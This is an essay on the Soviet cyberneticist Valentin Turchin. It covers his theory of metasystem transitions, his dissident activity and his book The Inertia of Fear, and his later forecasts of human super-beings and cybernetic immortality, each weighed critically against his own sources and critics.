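# Valentin Turchin on human integration, super-beings and cybernetic immortality

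## Who Turchin was and what a metasystem transition is

Valentin Fyodorovich Turchin (1931–2010) was a Soviet physicist and computer scientist who became a dissident, emigrated to the United States in 1977 and taught in New York until he retired. Programmers know him as the author of the language Refal, but he is more widely known for a theory of evolution drawn from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals, machines and societies. Turchin held that evolution takes its large steps when many separate systems come under a new level of control. He called such a step a metasystem transition. He thought humanity was in the middle of one and predicted that it would lead some people to join their nervous systems into larger beings whose members would not have to die.

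According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *About Valentin Turchin*, he graduated in theoretical physics from Moscow University in 1952, worked at an energy-physics institute in Obninsk until 1964, and then moved to the Keldysh Institute for Applied Mathematics in Moscow. There he turned to computing. Refal programs work by matching patterns in symbolic expressions, which suits them to analysing and rewriting other programs, and much of his later technical work went into that. He lost his post in 1974, by which time he was working closely with the physicist Andrei Sakharov and had founded the Moscow chapter of Amnesty International. After the Soviet authorities expelled him he spent two years at the Courant Institute in New York and twenty at the City College. Around 1990 he and his former student Cliff Joslyn founded the Principia Cybernetica Project, an attempt to build a complete philosophy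 out of cybernetic ideas, largely on the web; Francis Heylighen of the Free University of Brussels soon joined them. (The historian Peter Turchin, known for his work on social cycles, is his son.)

### Many systems and a new level above them

Turchin set out the theory in *The Phenomenon of Science*, which he wrote in 1970, according to the Principia Cybernetica Web. Columbia University Press published it in English in 1977. The theory starts from ordinary natural selection. In *The Initial Stages of Evolution*, Turchin explains that living things produce many copies of themselves with small random variations, and that selection works on the copies.

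Turchin defines the metasystem transition two chapters later, in *On the Path Toward the Human Being*. He begins with a system that already has a highest controlling device, the part that arose last and has the most complex organisation. Such systems multiply into A1, A2, A3 and so on, all of one kind, and then join into a single whole. As they join, a new subsystem, X, forms and controls them. The whole, made up of X and the A's, is a metasystem with respect to the A's, and the passage from the separate systems to the whole is the metasystem transition. The members change in the process. A free-living cell has to do everything for itself, whereas a muscle or nerve cell in an animal has specialised and can no longer live alone.

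Turchin also described the idea in functional terms, and he used this version more often. The activity that the top level performed before the transition becomes variable, and a new kind of activity controls it. He wrote this as a formula: control of the old activity = the new activity.

Some twenty years after the book he returned to the definition in a philosophical dialogue between himself and a sceptic, which opens with a part called *Epistemology*. There the transition reads

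S → S′ = C ∗ (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ),

where the S's are the original systems, C is the new controller and n is the number of systems that it holds together. The dialogue also has an arithmetical answer to the question why evolution should go by such jumps at all. Suppose that some units form a stable structure only when they stand in the right order. Five units have 5! = 120 possible orders, and trial and error can run through them all. A hundred units have 100!, about 10¹⁵⁸, and the age of the universe is far too short. But a small group can hit on a stable arrangement, and a successful group can then serve as a single unit in the next round of trials.

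This is a good argument for layers, because it explains why complicated things tend to consist of simpler things that were already stable. It does not show that each layer *controls* the one beneath it, which Turchin's later predictions require.

### What he meant by control

Turchin thought control was often defined too narrowly in engineering, where it tends to mean regulation, as when a thermostat compares a room's temperature with a set value and acts to close the gap. In the dialogue, he counts regulation as one case among many, alongside duplication, variation and exploration. In general, the controlling system acts directly on the controlled one, while the controlled system acts back only through some representation of its own state. An animal, for instance, can act directly on its surroundings, but in this scheme they affect its decisions only through its perception of them. Similarly,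 a computer program overwrites its data freely, while the data influence the program only at certain points, such as a test of whether x is less than y.

The controller narrows the range of things that something else can do. Turchin insisted that this need not be compulsion, because control is "only a limitation of freedom, not necessarily its elimination". Someone who leads you out of a maze by the hand is controlling you, as is a mother who kisses her child or a society that offers its adults jobs. When the sceptic objects that control can also increase freedom, as when one lets a man out of jail, Turchin replies that one does this by restricting the locks and the jailers.

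Turchin used the broad sense partly as a defence against readers who saw Stalinism in words like "hierarchy" and "integration". But by his own reckoning, it makes even a hydrogen molecule a metasystem, because the shared electron shell holds two protons near a fixed distance from each other and pulls them back when something disturbs them. Crystallisation counts too. If almost anything whose parts hold together qualifies, then saying that development goes by metasystem transitions excludes very little, and the theory's value depends on the particular sequence of transitions that Turchin thought he could see in the history of life.

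### The ladder

Joslyn (1992) compressed that sequence into one chain, running from culture at the top down to control of position. Set out from the bottom, with the illustrations that Turchin liked to use, it looks like this:

| Level | What it controls | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | Position | Cilia and flagella move parts of a cell that had drifted at random |
| Simple reflex ("irritability") | Movement | A hydra pricked with a needle squeezes itself into a ball |
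| Complex reflex | Simple reflexes | An ant follows elaborate programmes that it has from birth |
| Associating | Complex reflexes | A dog learns that a whistle means food |
| Thinking | Associating | A person imagines a combination never yet met in experience |
| Culture | Thinking | A language and a science shape what its members can think |

The first movements of living things were unrelated to their surroundings. The simple reflex then tied movement to a stimulus. In a complex reflex, a net of nerve cells links stimulus and response, so the response can also depend on the animal's internal state and its goal. These connections are still fixed at birth. Learning lets them change, but only through what the animal happens to experience.

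Turchin worked out the step to thinking more carefully than the others. A dog may know how to drag a bench to a fence and how to jump over the fence from a bench that is already there. Turchin argued that it will not combine the two unless somebody has trained it to, because dragging the bench brings no reward by itself. He restated the case as a table of known connections between situations. A leads to B, C or D; D leads to I, among others; and I leads to the goal, Z. An animal that finds no direct line from A to Z in its table is stuck or flounders. A person adds new lines to the table in imagination, tries A → B → E, discards it, and arrives at A → D → I → Z without having taken a step. Trial and error in the imagination is faster, and a mistake that would be fatal in reality does no harm there.

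Turchin called his account of thinking a hypothesis. He knew that some apes pile up boxes to reach food, and he treated them as showing the rudiments of imagination. In the dialogue, when the sceptic starts to bring up a clever pet, he interrupts to say that he is talking about a schematic dog. The rungs are therefore idealised types of behaviour, with no claim about how any real brain produces them. This makes the ladder a useful way to arrange what biologists know, but weak evidence for a law.

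Culture differs from the other transitions because the systems that join are whole organisms. Ants had already formed societies in which an individual cannot survive alone, but Turchin considered the anthill a dead end. Ants cooperate over food and reproduction but have no "contact by brain". Humans have it through language, which conveys one person's model of the world to another and preserves it for later generations.

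### From arithmetic to algebra

The example that shows the mechanism best comes from mathematics. The ninth-century scholar al-Khwarizmi wrote a textbook on solving equations, and Turchin, in *The Phenomenon of Science*, works through one of this kind in modern notation:

7x − 11 = 5x − 3.

Al-Khwarizmi had no negative numbers, so he first got rid of the subtractions. His procedure *al-jabr*, which gave algebra its name, moves a subtracted quantity to the other side, where it becomes an addition. Applying it twice gives 7x + 3 = 5x + 11. His second procedure, *al-muqabala*, subtracts the same amount from both sides. Subtracting 3 and then 5x leaves 2x = 8, so x = 4.

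Turchin held that someone looking for the value of x is doing arithmetic, even when a teacher supplies a general recipe for problems of that type, because the object of the work is still a number. Algebra begins when people work on the equations themselves and ask which changes to an equation leave its solution unchanged. *Al-jabr* is already such an operation, since it acts on the equation and would make no sense applied to the number 4. A formula such as 2x = 8, which directs operations on numbers, is now itself subject to higher-level rules that direct operations on formulas.

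Once mathematicians could transform equations by rule, they produced a great many formulas. Problems that had looked unrelated could be solved with the same few steps, and new classes of equation became worth writing down. In the sixteenth century, Italian mathematicians found general solutions for equations containing x³ and then x⁴. They also found it useful to admit "numbers" that ordinary arithmetic did not include, such as negative and imaginary ones. Symbolic notation helped the change along because it made equations easier to see as objects that could be manipulated.

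Turchin thought this burst of growth typical and called it the law of the branching growth of the penultimate level. In his account, the controller begins to form while the units are still few, rather than after they become too numerous to manage. This is because trial and error can find a working combination only on a small scale. Once the combination works, each additional unit is useful, and the units multiply. They are "penultimate" because they are one level below the newest. In the example, the rules of algebra are the newest level and the equations are the units that multiply.

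He saw the same sequence elsewhere. Nucleic acids grew to many thousands of units after the code that specifies proteins with four nucleotides appeared. The cerebral cortex, where he thought associations were stored, expanded after control of associating appeared. The dialogue adds the example of Greek geometry. Egyptian and Babylonian mathematicians had formulas but no proofs, and their mathematics hardly changed for up to two thousand years. The Greeks introduced proof, a higher activity that examines and produces formulas, and within a century or two they had created most of what schools still teach. These examples are suggestive, but Turchin chose them knowing how they turned out. A real test of the law would require a way to recognise the new controller before the growth begins.

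Mathematics went beyond algebra when the German mathematician David Hilbert made proofs themselves the object of a theory. Kurt Gödel then proved that such formal systems contain statements that nobody can prove or refute within them. In *From Step to Step*, Turchin compares this kind of ascent to a child on a giant staircase. For years the first step is too high, but once the child can climb it, the child can climb all the others. He called the metasystem transition the "universal quantum of development".

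### What the theory can say about the future

Turchin regarded only the latest transition, social integration, as unfinished. He wrote that it was going on very intensively and that no one could say for sure how far it would go. If every earlier transition joined systems of one kind under a controller that none of them had alone, and people are now the systems being joined, one can ask what their controller will be. The dialogue cites the exponential growth of well-organised societies as an instance of the law of the penultimate level, which is a hint that the process is well under way.

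Heylighen was not convinced that society had made the transition. He thought that social integration had so far produced only a "supersystem", which constrains how people exchange thoughts but does not govern how new systems of thinking develop. Turchin answered that society as a whole turns the thoughts of individuals into systems of thinking and implants these in the next generation, and that an isolated person could not create our culture in a million years. His reply shows that culture depends on society. Whether society also *controls* thought, as a nervous system controls muscles, is a separate question, and it is hard to see what would settle it under the loose definition of control. Both men could agree that integration had further to go.

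Turchin was cautious about whether there would be further transitions. He wrote that the basic law of evolution is probabilistic. It does not dictate any single outcome, but it rules some out, much as the conservation of energy does. Humanity may destroy itself, or it may be in an evolutionary dead end, as he believed insects are, if human beings turn out to be unsuited to joining into anything larger. He also had no general account of how a new controller arises; the dialogue concedes that the mechanics depend on the physical nature of the system. Without such an account, the theory cannot date the next transition, and it can describe the next controller only by analogy with earlier ones.

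He did not always keep within these limits. In the same dialogue he warned that everything which does not develop perishes, and that a humanity with goals incompatible with further integration would ultimately die out. This predicts what will happen, which is a much stronger claim than a boundary between the possible and the impossible can support. Turchin himself noted that single-celled and very simple organisms still make up most of the mass of living things. They have survived for billions of years without the later transitions.

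## The 1970s: joined nervous systems and a free society

Turchin's forecast of joined nervous systems is in the last chapter of *The Phenomenon of Science*. The newest works he cites there date from 1966, which fits a book finished in 1970. Joslyn (1986), in *The Phenomenon of Science, by Valentin F. Turchin*, records that no Soviet publisher had issued the book. The reason was probably political. By 1973 Turchin was defending Sakharov in public, and the chapter describes totalitarian life in a way that any Soviet censor would have recognized as a portrait of the Soviet Union.

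### A single network of nerves

Turchin already called humanity a "super-being" whose members were connected by language, with science as part of its brain. He also had "no doubt" that different people's nervous systems would one day exchange information directly, and he thought the day might not be far off. A joined network would also need a higher system to control it, as his theory of metasystem transitions requires. He did not describe a device or suggest how many people it might join. The forecast takes up one paragraph, under the heading "Questions, Questions . . .".

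Turchin was more interested in how integration would feel from within. One possibility was that people's minds would stay as they are, and the controller would be something alien above them to which they had no direct access. The other was that their consciousness would merge into "a single Supreme Soul". Turchin thought the merger both more probable and more attractive. It attracted him because he found it hard to bear that people always die before they can see their plans carried out, and a merged consciousness would be immortal in principle, just as the human race is.

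He did not explain why the merger was more probable, and his own comparisons with biology suggest the opposite. A whole brain controls its nerve cells, but nobody supposes that each cell shares the brain's thoughts. People, unlike cells, have a consciousness that could merge, so the comparison doesn't rule the merger out, but it gives no reason to expect it. He still kept the forecast. Heylighen and Campbell (1995), in *Selection of Organization at the Social Level*, quote a 1981 version in which the merged mind has become an "Over-Soul", a word Turchin took from the American essayist Ralph Waldo Emerson.

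All this would come too late for anyone alive in 1970, so Turchin asked whether a present-day person could be connected across time with the future superconsciousness and live again in some form. He saw no way for this to happen and thought cosmic evolution had no need of it. In his view people, like the apes they came from, "are not worth resurrection". He wanted the will to immortality, the human protest against death, to be directed at what people create, since that is what remains of them.

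But he also wrote that while science understood something of the chemistry of life, consciousness and the will were still a riddle, and "great surprises are possible".

### No final controller

Turchin was not sure that later generations would want to join their nervous systems, and he was more worried about who would decide what they wanted. People were already manipulating each other's desires, and detailed knowledge of the brain would make this much easier. He feared a society like those in the novels of Yevgeny Zamyatin and Aldous Huxley, perfectly stable and, as far as its members could tell, perfectly happy. He saw this as a trap because development would stop.

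As a safeguard, Turchin proposed that no control structure should ever be the highest one "finally and irreversibly". However large a system became, a further metasystem transition had to remain possible. He also argued that if evolution is wandering through a labyrinth and takes the corridor on the right, people should remember the one on the left and be able to return to it. They should preserve as many variations as they can, even if only in miniature, and never permanently cut off a possibility. Historians already keep a written record of the path, but Turchin doubted that this was enough and suggested that "conscious parallelism" might be needed in solving all social problems.

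Turchin's argument here depends mostly on the rule about preserving alternatives. A controller that already governs everything can hardly guarantee its own replacement, so the guarantee must come from something it does not govern. Turchin did not say what that would be. He put his hope in the idea of evolution, which seemed to persist once people had accepted it, and he wondered whether his generation had a duty to pass on the desire for development to its descendants. But fixing what later generations desire, even if it is change, is very close to the manipulation he feared.

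### How individualism and totalitarianism feed each other

Turchin saw the same danger in existing states, which increasingly regulated what their citizens did and told them what to need and think. He thought social integration had a basic contradiction, because people had to become part of a growing whole, yet each had to remain free and creative. He described two ways of failing to reconcile these demands.

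Individualists treat society as a way for people to coexist peacefully and draw private benefits. Turchin thought this left life without higher meaning. He believed individualism had survived only as a "parasite" on religious traditions that were hostile to it in principle. In his view, when those traditions collapse, individualism spreads unchecked, and people who need to belong to something turn to totalitarianism in protest.

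Turchin thought totalitarian rulers drew their strength from satisfying that need. They build a single state hierarchy and an ideology that every citizen must adopt as a personal worldview. People in such a state typically have prohibitions they cannot break. A curious scientist may lose his curiosity as he approaches certain subjects, and a man who is ready to die for his country may still tremble before its leader. If such a person does come to see his condition, he wants only to be left alone, so he submits to everything while believing in nothing. Turchin called him "a miserable and cowardly individualist living in a totalitarian state".

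Turchin seems to have based the second half of this circle on people he had met. The first half is much weaker. He gave no historical case of individualism turning into totalitarianism, and Britain and the United States, individualist by most accounts, had not become totalitarian.

Turchin's solution was to pursue integration consciously while preserving creative freedom. He thought that culture could not develop further without integration, and that evolution would stop without personal creativity, which he believed drove it in the human age. He therefore expected totalitarian states to decay.

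He also argued that integration makes each person's choices matter more. Individual differences average out only when the parts of a system are independent of one another, he said, so a "little person" is wrong to reason that one vote or protest among three billion people must make no difference. In a closely connected system small differences can grow, as in the rhyme where a missing horseshoe nail leads to a lame horse, a dead commander and a fleeing army. He admitted that nobody can foresee where such a chain will lead, and he advised acting on good general principles and treating every situation as if it were a crisis.

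### Cells that keep their functions

Turchin relied on an analogy to argue that integration and freedom can go together, which the points above do not show. When cells join into a body, he wrote, they keep exchanging matter and dividing, and these functions give rise to the life of the body. He saw the creative act of free will as the corresponding "biological" function of a human being, so he argued that an integrated society should preserve it as an "inviolable foundation".

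The biology does not support him well. Many body cells keep dividing, but within limits that the body sets, and in animals only the germ cells, which give rise to eggs and sperm, normally pass their genes on to a new body. The descendants of a skin cell die with the animal. A cell that escapes the limits and divides freely may start a tumour. Body cells can therefore still divide, but they lose their independence in doing so, and Turchin wanted people to keep theirs.

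Heylighen and Campbell explain why even this much integration is hard to achieve. Similar units that live on the same resources tend to compete, which often leaves them all worse off. Trees in a forest grow taller as they compete for light, and end up with the same light as before but more exposure to the wind. Units that cooperated would do better, but one that takes the benefits without contributing does better still, so selection favours free riders until cooperation breaks down.

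Bodies largely escape this because their cells carry the same genes, so a cell that helps the body also helps copies of its own genes to survive. Cells still compete to divide, and signals between neighbouring cells have to hold them in check. Selection among whole organisms maintains those signals. This kind of integration is rare. Heylighen and Campbell cite the biologist Leo Buss, who counted 23 groups of protists, which are mostly single-celled organisms. Seventeen of these groups have multicellular members, but only plants, fungi and animals developed specialised cells in more than a handful of species. Ant colonies solve the problem differently, by making the workers sterile.

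People are neither sterile nor genetically identical, so they still compete with those they cooperate with. Heylighen and Campbell call the result "a profoundly ambivalent social animal". They think culture partly takes the place of shared genes, because people tend to adopt the beliefs of the majority, and groups whose beliefs favour cooperation can then displace other groups. But loyalty to one's own group usually comes with hostility to outsiders. They also doubt Turchin's prediction that nations would unite under a world government, because selection between groups needs rival groups and a worldwide society would have none.

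This removes Turchin's main reason for thinking that integration preserves freedom, though it does not show that the two are incompatible. Joined nervous systems might solve the problem of competition if a merged consciousness gave people the common interest that shared genes give to cells. But the merger would do so by ending the separate wills whose creativity Turchin wanted to protect. If people kept their separate minds, they would presumably also keep their reasons to compete. The outcome Turchin found more attractive is therefore harder to reconcile with his politics.

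### The 1970 letter and its consequences

In the year he finished the book, Turchin joined Sakharov and the historian Roy Medvedev in writing to Leonid Brezhnev and the Soviet leadership. According to the Andrei Sakharov Foundation's *56th anniversary of Letter of the Three*, they asked for a free and open debate on democratisation and proposed fourteen reforms, including free elections, judicial reform, the release of all prisoners of conscience and more investment in education and the environment. They wrote in an academic tone and appealed to the leaders' own interests, arguing that without democratisation the country would fall further behind in technology, education and healthcare.

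In his book, Turchin cited American estimates that researchers could have avoided 10 to 20 percent of scientific research and design work if they had known of similar work already done, and that the United States had lost $1.25 billion as a result. He also reported that Soviet examiners rejected 40 percent of applications for invention certificates for coal-cutting machine designs as repetitions in 1946, and 85 percent in 1961. He blamed poor systems for storing and finding information and did not mention censorship, but state restrictions on what scientists may read and discuss can only make the problem worse.

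The authorities answered the letter with harassment and searches. In September 1973 Turchin published a statement in the West that defended and explained Sakharov's views on international problems. The following July Sakharov appealed to the world's scientists on his behalf. A Chronicle of Current Events' *Letters and Statements, December 1974 (34.19)* (1974), part of the dissidents' underground bulletin, preserves the appeal. Sakharov wrote that because of the 1973 statement Turchin could no longer do any scientific or teaching work and had been "condemned to unemployment and privations". The Soviet state could also prosecute people without jobs for "parasitism".

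By then Turchin had helped to start the Moscow group of Amnesty International, whose origins the historian Benjamin Nathans traces in *Soviet human rights activists to Amnesty International*. He and other dissidents applied for affiliation in October 1973. Amnesty's leaders were divided over the application. Seán MacBride, who led its executive committee, was cultivating contacts with the Kremlin and argued that a local group could not function in a country with so few civil liberties. Amnesty recognised the group in September 1974, and MacBride resigned. Amnesty's rules barred the members from taking up the cases of Soviet prisoners, so they campaigned for people in other countries and helped to obtain releases in Spain, Sri Lanka and Uruguay.

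Turchin saw more in this than charity. In 1976 he and another member, Vladimir Albrekht, wrote to Amnesty's international council that only its principles and methods could lead to a "genuine integration of free people", within one state or across the planet. He was applying the idea from his book to practical politics, and Amnesty was the closest thing he had to a working example, because its members chose to join and took up the cause of strangers without giving up their own opinions. But the Moscow group had only eleven founding members, and the KGB soon began dismantling it.

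On 18 April 1975 officials searched Turchin's home for more than twelve hours and took about 200 items. A Chronicle of Current Events' *18 Apr ’75 (36.2)* (1975) lists a volume of Solzhenitsyn's *The Gulag Archipelago*, Amnesty documents, and Turchin's personal papers and handwritten notes. This search may be the source of a story that the KGB seized half the manuscript of *The Inertia of Fear*. The notes could have included drafts, but no book manuscript is listed.

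Early in 1977 Turchin and Medvedev appealed to Europe's socialist and communist parties in defence of the Moscow Helsinki Group, which monitored Soviet observance of human rights. They called the official charges against it "totally false and provocative" (A Chronicle of Current Events, *Letters & Statements, Jan-Mar ’77 (44.27)*). The police arrested the group's leader, the physicist Yury Orlov, on 10 February. Four days later Turchin received a "final warning" (Chronicle, chronology of December 1976 to March 1977). He accepted the KGB's offer of emigration and left in October.

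### *The Inertia of Fear*

The political book has several dates because Turchin wrote it in stages. Wikiwand's *Valentin Turchin* describes the autumn 1968 version as a pamphlet, which circulated in samizdat, the unofficial copying of texts that the censors would not pass. Joslyn dates the whole work to that year, but the long book came later. Its first part was in samizdat by December 1975, and Khronika Press published the full Russian text in 1977. In January 1978, Radio Liberty broadcast the last two chapters in Russian in *Special programme / Valentin Turchin, The Inertia of Fear* (1978). The English edition, *The inertia of fear and the scientific worldview* (Turchin, 1981), is revised and includes more of his cybernetic social theory.

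The title is best read as a diagnosis of the Soviet Union after Stalin. The state had turned away from mass terror and was jailing far fewer people for peaceful dissent, yet most citizens still behaved as if the terror might return at any moment. Their fear had outlasted much of its cause, like a body that keeps moving after the push has stopped. This fear would also explain why a scientist might lose his curiosity near forbidden subjects without a policeman to stop him.

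The English edition has three parts, "Totalitarianism", "Socialism" and "Totalitarianism or Socialism?". A Chronicle of Current Events' *Samizdat Update, December 1975 (38.20)* (1975) summarises the first, in which Turchin drew on his own life to describe the Soviet system and its ideology. His main thesis was that Soviet totalitarianism "ends up in a static regime". He feared the same dead end for humanity as a whole, but in the Soviet Union it was already visible and lacked the happiness. He also criticised historical materialism, the Marxist theory that economic conditions drive history, as a scientist and cyberneticist.

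Turchin nevertheless called himself a socialist, though not a Marxist one. He defined socialism as "a religion which proclaims the integration of mankind as its supreme goal", and by religion he meant a set of ultimate desires. A person may want to read a report to prepare for a meeting, and want to prepare in order to do well at work, but if one keeps asking why, one reaches goals that nothing further justifies. Scientists can tell people what their actions will lead to, but cannot supply the final goal. In *The Phenomenon of Science* he had compared having science without such a goal to studying a train timetable without knowing where one wants to go. For Turchin, socialism supplies the goal, which is the good of society as a whole.

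By this definition, the Soviet Union could call itself socialist and still be the opposite of what Turchin wanted, so the third part could present totalitarianism and socialism as alternatives. He favoured gradual democratic change and wanted critics to find a way out of the dead end without treating the rulers as enemies. Defining socialism by its goals leaves open who controls the economy, which was the first question for Orlov in an essay that circulated at the same time. He thought a monopoly of economic initiative was almost the same as a monopoly of political initiative, and proposed a socialism in which economic initiative would be decentralised and private, though without private property.

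Turchin did have a design for political institutions, which Joslyn describes. It rests on the difference between people one knows of, such as celebrities and most politicians, and people with whom one has a close emotional or intellectual bond. A person can maintain only a limited number of close bonds, certainly fewer than a hundred. Turchin wanted to build all of society from these bonds. Relatives and close friends would form groups of perhaps ten, and each group would choose one member by consensus to sit in a group at the next level. These delegates would have time to form close bonds with one another before choosing a delegate of their own, and so on up to a single group for the world.

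The number of levels is log N / log v, where N is the population and v is the size of each group. For five billion people in groups of ten, this gives 9.7, so about ten levels would be enough. A person who takes part in groups up to level *l* needs *l*(v − 1) close bonds, which comes to about 87 for the president of the world.

This is a metasystem transition repeated ten times, and it puts the rule against final controllers into practice, because any group could recall its representative from any higher level. But 87 close bonds is near the limit of a hundred. Messages would also pass through ten levels, and Heylighen and Campbell point out that information travelling up and down such a chain arrives late and distorted. Close groups also tend to favour their own members. Joslyn's examples of Western institutions that already depend on close bonds include businesses that recruit by nepotism.

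## 1989 to 1999: super-beings and cybernetic immortality

Turchin's 1970 book gave one paragraph to the idea of joining nervous systems. In October 1989, when he had been in New York for over a decade, he and Joslyn built a programme around it in *The Cybernetic Manifesto*, the founding statement of Principia Cybernetica. About half of the manifesto's 21 short points deal with physical integration or immortality. They sent it to an electronic mailing list that autumn. The first part appeared in print the next year in *Communications* (Turchin and Joslyn, 1990), in the journal *Kybernetes*, and the second part followed an issue later.

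Turchin, Joslyn and Heylighen developed the ideas in short web pages between 1991 and 1997. Turchin also defended them at length in his dialogue with a sceptic, which opens with *Epistemology* and was published in 1995 in a special issue of *World Futures*. In Principia Cybernetica's *Special Issue on "The Quantum of Evolution"*, which introduces that issue, Heylighen and Joslyn call the sceptic "an imaginary discussant", though real critics had made several of his complaints. Quotations from the dialogue follow the web text, dated July 1999.

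### Width and depth

In the Manifesto, Turchin and Joslyn predicted that integration would continue in two dimensions. In "width", existing cultures would grow into a world society with a world government, and people would bring the whole biosphere under their control. In "depth", individual people would physically join into "human super-beings" by connecting their nervous systems directly.

Integration in width would eventually include everyone and needs no new technology, whereas integration in depth needs a great deal of it and, as Turchin insisted, the consent of each member. Only integration in depth offers immortality. In 1970 Turchin had used "super-being" to mean humanity as a whole. Now he thought there could be several super-beings, and most people would not belong to any of them.

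### Four kinds of immortality

Turchin remembered first grasping, as a child, that he would die. In the dialogue he calls the feeling "worse than pain" and compares it to being on death row. Some people forget it, while others keep feeling that whatever they do is in vain. Turchin thought that religions, philosophies and civilisations came from human rebellion against the knowledge of death, which animals lack although they too want to live. People choose their highest goals freely, so they have many ethical teachings, but he and Joslyn held that the will to immortality was common to them all.

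That is too strong, because Epicurus taught that death is nothing to us, and many Buddhists hope for an end to rebirth. Neither is a wish to last for ever, but both are responses to death, so Turchin may be right about where such teachings come from.

Turchin distinguished four kinds of immortality. The metaphysical kind is the survival of the soul that traditional religions promise. In *Metaphysical immortality*, Turchin (1991) included the migration of souls in this kind. He objected that metaphysical immortality exists only as a concept, since it involves nothing physical, and he thought scientific criticism was making it steadily more "abstract and pale".

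Creative immortality is the survival of what a person has done. Few people now read Aristotle or Newton, but later science depends on their work and so preserves it. In Principia Cybernetica's *Creative immortality*, Turchin retells the story of Archimedes, who told a Roman soldier that he could kill him but should spare his drawings. Turchin admitted that this kind of survival might seem "rather pale", but said it was quite real to imaginative people.

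He also needed constructive deeds to last and destructive ones to disappear, because he told good from evil by whether a deed lasted. He wrote that acts that go against evolution will be "drowned in chaos". But in 1970 he had used the rhyme about the missing horseshoe nail to argue that small causes grow in a closely connected system. By that reasoning, a blacksmith whose carelessness loses a battle changes history as permanently as Newton did. If every act can have lasting effects, permanence cannot be used to tell good acts from bad ones.

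The Manifesto leaves out biological immortality, the endless continuation of the bodies people have now. Turchin (1991), in *Biological immortality*, gave three reasons for doubting it. Ageing may be so fundamental to how the body works that nobody can stop it without rebuilding the whole body. A fatal accident also becomes more likely the longer one lives. Finally, repeating the same cycle of actions and feelings for ever, without developing, seemed to him "a nightmare".

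The remaining option was cybernetic immortality, in which a person's mental organisation outlasts the material that carried it. In Principia Cybernetica's *Cybernetic Immortality*, Joslyn, Turchin and Heylighen claim that this includes biological immortality, and they propose another route through a computer that comes to know its user. They concede that their ideas are "still abstract and vague".

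### A change of mind about resurrection

In 1970 Turchin saw no way for an individual to return and no need for it in cosmic evolution. By 1989 he and Joslyn were writing that human immortality was "on the agenda of Cosmic Evolution". The Manifesto does not mention the earlier view. It survives only in a remark that people alive today can think realistically only of creative immortality, followed by "although -- who knows?"

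The basic premise had hardly changed since 1970, when Turchin described the soul as a form, or organisation, of moving matter. He asked then whether it was so important what carried this organisation: nerves and muscles, rock, letters, or the way of life of one's descendants. He thought that people who dig down to the core of their personality find certain unrepeatable creative acts. If so, a book can carry what matters about its author.

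In 1989 Turchin wanted instead to save the ability to go on creating, which requires the whole organisation to keep running. The Manifesto calls it "a shame to die before realizing one hundredth of what you have conceived". A finished book preserves what its author managed to write down, but not the ideas the author would have had next.

### The argument from genes

Turchin's case that evolution favours immortality has four steps:

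1. A person is a very complex organisation of matter. Consciousness belongs to its highest level of control, and the organisation can survive a partial, perhaps even a complete, change of material.
2. In biological evolution, novelty comes from mutations in genes, and bodies serve as the trials. The genes had to persist, while the bodies had to die to make room for new ones.
3. Since the rise of culture, novelty has come mainly from human brains. The brain used to be one of the things that evolution tried out, but it is now the source of the trials.
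4. Evolution therefore no longer gains anything from human death, and the loss of a creative mind is "an evolutionary absurdity".

The second step relies on doubtful biology. Most biologists now think ageing evolved because natural selection has little effect on what happens to an animal late in life, when most of its breeding is over. If they are right, bodies do not age in order to make room.

The third step has a bigger problem, which is easiest to see in a later version. In *Memetic Evolution*, Joslyn and Turchin (1993) gave the role of genes to "memes", the units of culture that people pass on to one another. Memes can exist in brains, but also in books, computers and organisations. If memes correspond to genes, then brains would seem to correspond to bodies, which Turchin himself treated as expendable. The analogy then gives a reason to keep Newton's laws but not Newton himself, so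 it supports only the creative immortality that Turchin already had.

He had a better argument that does not depend on genes. Most of what a person knows is never written down or taught, so it is lost when they die, and someone else has to learn it from the beginning. The loss is real, but it is a matter of degree, and better records and longer apprenticeships would also reduce it.

### The sceptic's objections

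The sceptic objects that Turchin writes about nature as if it were a thinking being that plans ahead, when evolution is the result of many blind actions. "Objection sustained," Turchin replies. He asks the sceptic to take the argument as a metaphor and says it can easily be translated into stricter language, but he does not translate it. Joslyn had made the same complaint about Turchin's two books in 1986, citing sentences such as "Nature's next task is to control movement". He hoped that such wording was due to the translation and to the books being meant for general readers. In 1989 he put his name to a Manifesto in which nature "creates by experimenting on genes".

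A stricter version of the argument might be that a society which keeps its creative people alive will develop faster than one which loses them, and will therefore tend to replace it. This doesn't require nature to have a purpose, but it does require very old minds to remain creative, which the sceptic doubts. He says that births and deaths supply new brains for new situations, and that without them millions of old people would be stuck in the notions of their youth.

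Turchin answers that births will continue and that he expects the universe to have room for everyone. He also thinks minds will keep changing once they no longer depend on their present biological material. Genes have mutated so much that human chromosomes are "a far cry" from those of viruses, and immortal persons may come to differ from us just as much.

The point about births answers only part of the worry, which is about influence as well as numbers. New minds may find it hard to change anything if the old ones never leave and already hold the highest positions. Turchin's other answer gives up a good deal of what immortality was for. Someone who dreads annihilation may take little comfort in a successor who resembles him only as much as he resembles a virus. Turchin believed that a person's "defining principle" would stay fixed through these changes, as the gene's had, but he did not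 say what it was.

The sceptic then points out that genes are not immortal. They decay with the body, and bad mutations die out. Turchin replies that he means the form of a gene, whichever atoms carry it. To him, a copied gene is the same gene, and a thing remains the same as long as it changes only a little at a time. "An object is its history," he says, and he finds the sudden disintegration of the soul unjustifiable.

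This deals with decay but not with extinction. Genes last because selection keeps the useful ones and discards the rest, so a close parallel would give immortality only to people who passed some test. A gene can also exist in billions of places at once without difficulty, but a living man whose mind was copied into a machine would still face his own death.

### Whether a value follows from the facts

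Turchin still held that science cannot supply a final goal. "Goals can be logically derived only from goals, not from knowledge," he wrote in Principia Cybernetica's *Science and human values* in 1991. He believed that evolution and the will to immortality could connect knowledge to goals, because people can learn from evolution which acts will last, and the will to immortality gives them a reason to care. It follows that anyone who wants to last should contribute to what lasts. In the dialogue he accepts that this does not bind anyone else: "If you do not want it, you can do whatever you please."

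This is consistent and modest, but Turchin and his colleagues often claimed more. In Principia Cybernetica's *Will for immortality*, they deny that anyone can deduce values from nature, and then call the will to immortality "not only desirable, but also evolutionarily demanded". The same page has a warning in brackets that the persistence of genes does not make immortality an evolutionary necessity.

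In the dialogue, Turchin calls immortality "the only natural supreme goal", because nobody invented it and it needs no blind faith. In 1970 he had attacked the theory of natural values, arguing that nature gives people no goals and that nothing is natural for a human being except endless development.

The sceptic tests this by saying that his mortal life suits him very well. Turchin calls him a fundamentalist. When the sceptic proposes to let evolution proceed as it does, Turchin calls that attitude unethical. The sceptic replies that Turchin cannot call anything unethical without first justifying an ethics of his own. Turchin answers, "This is quite true, again," and returns to the conditional argument.

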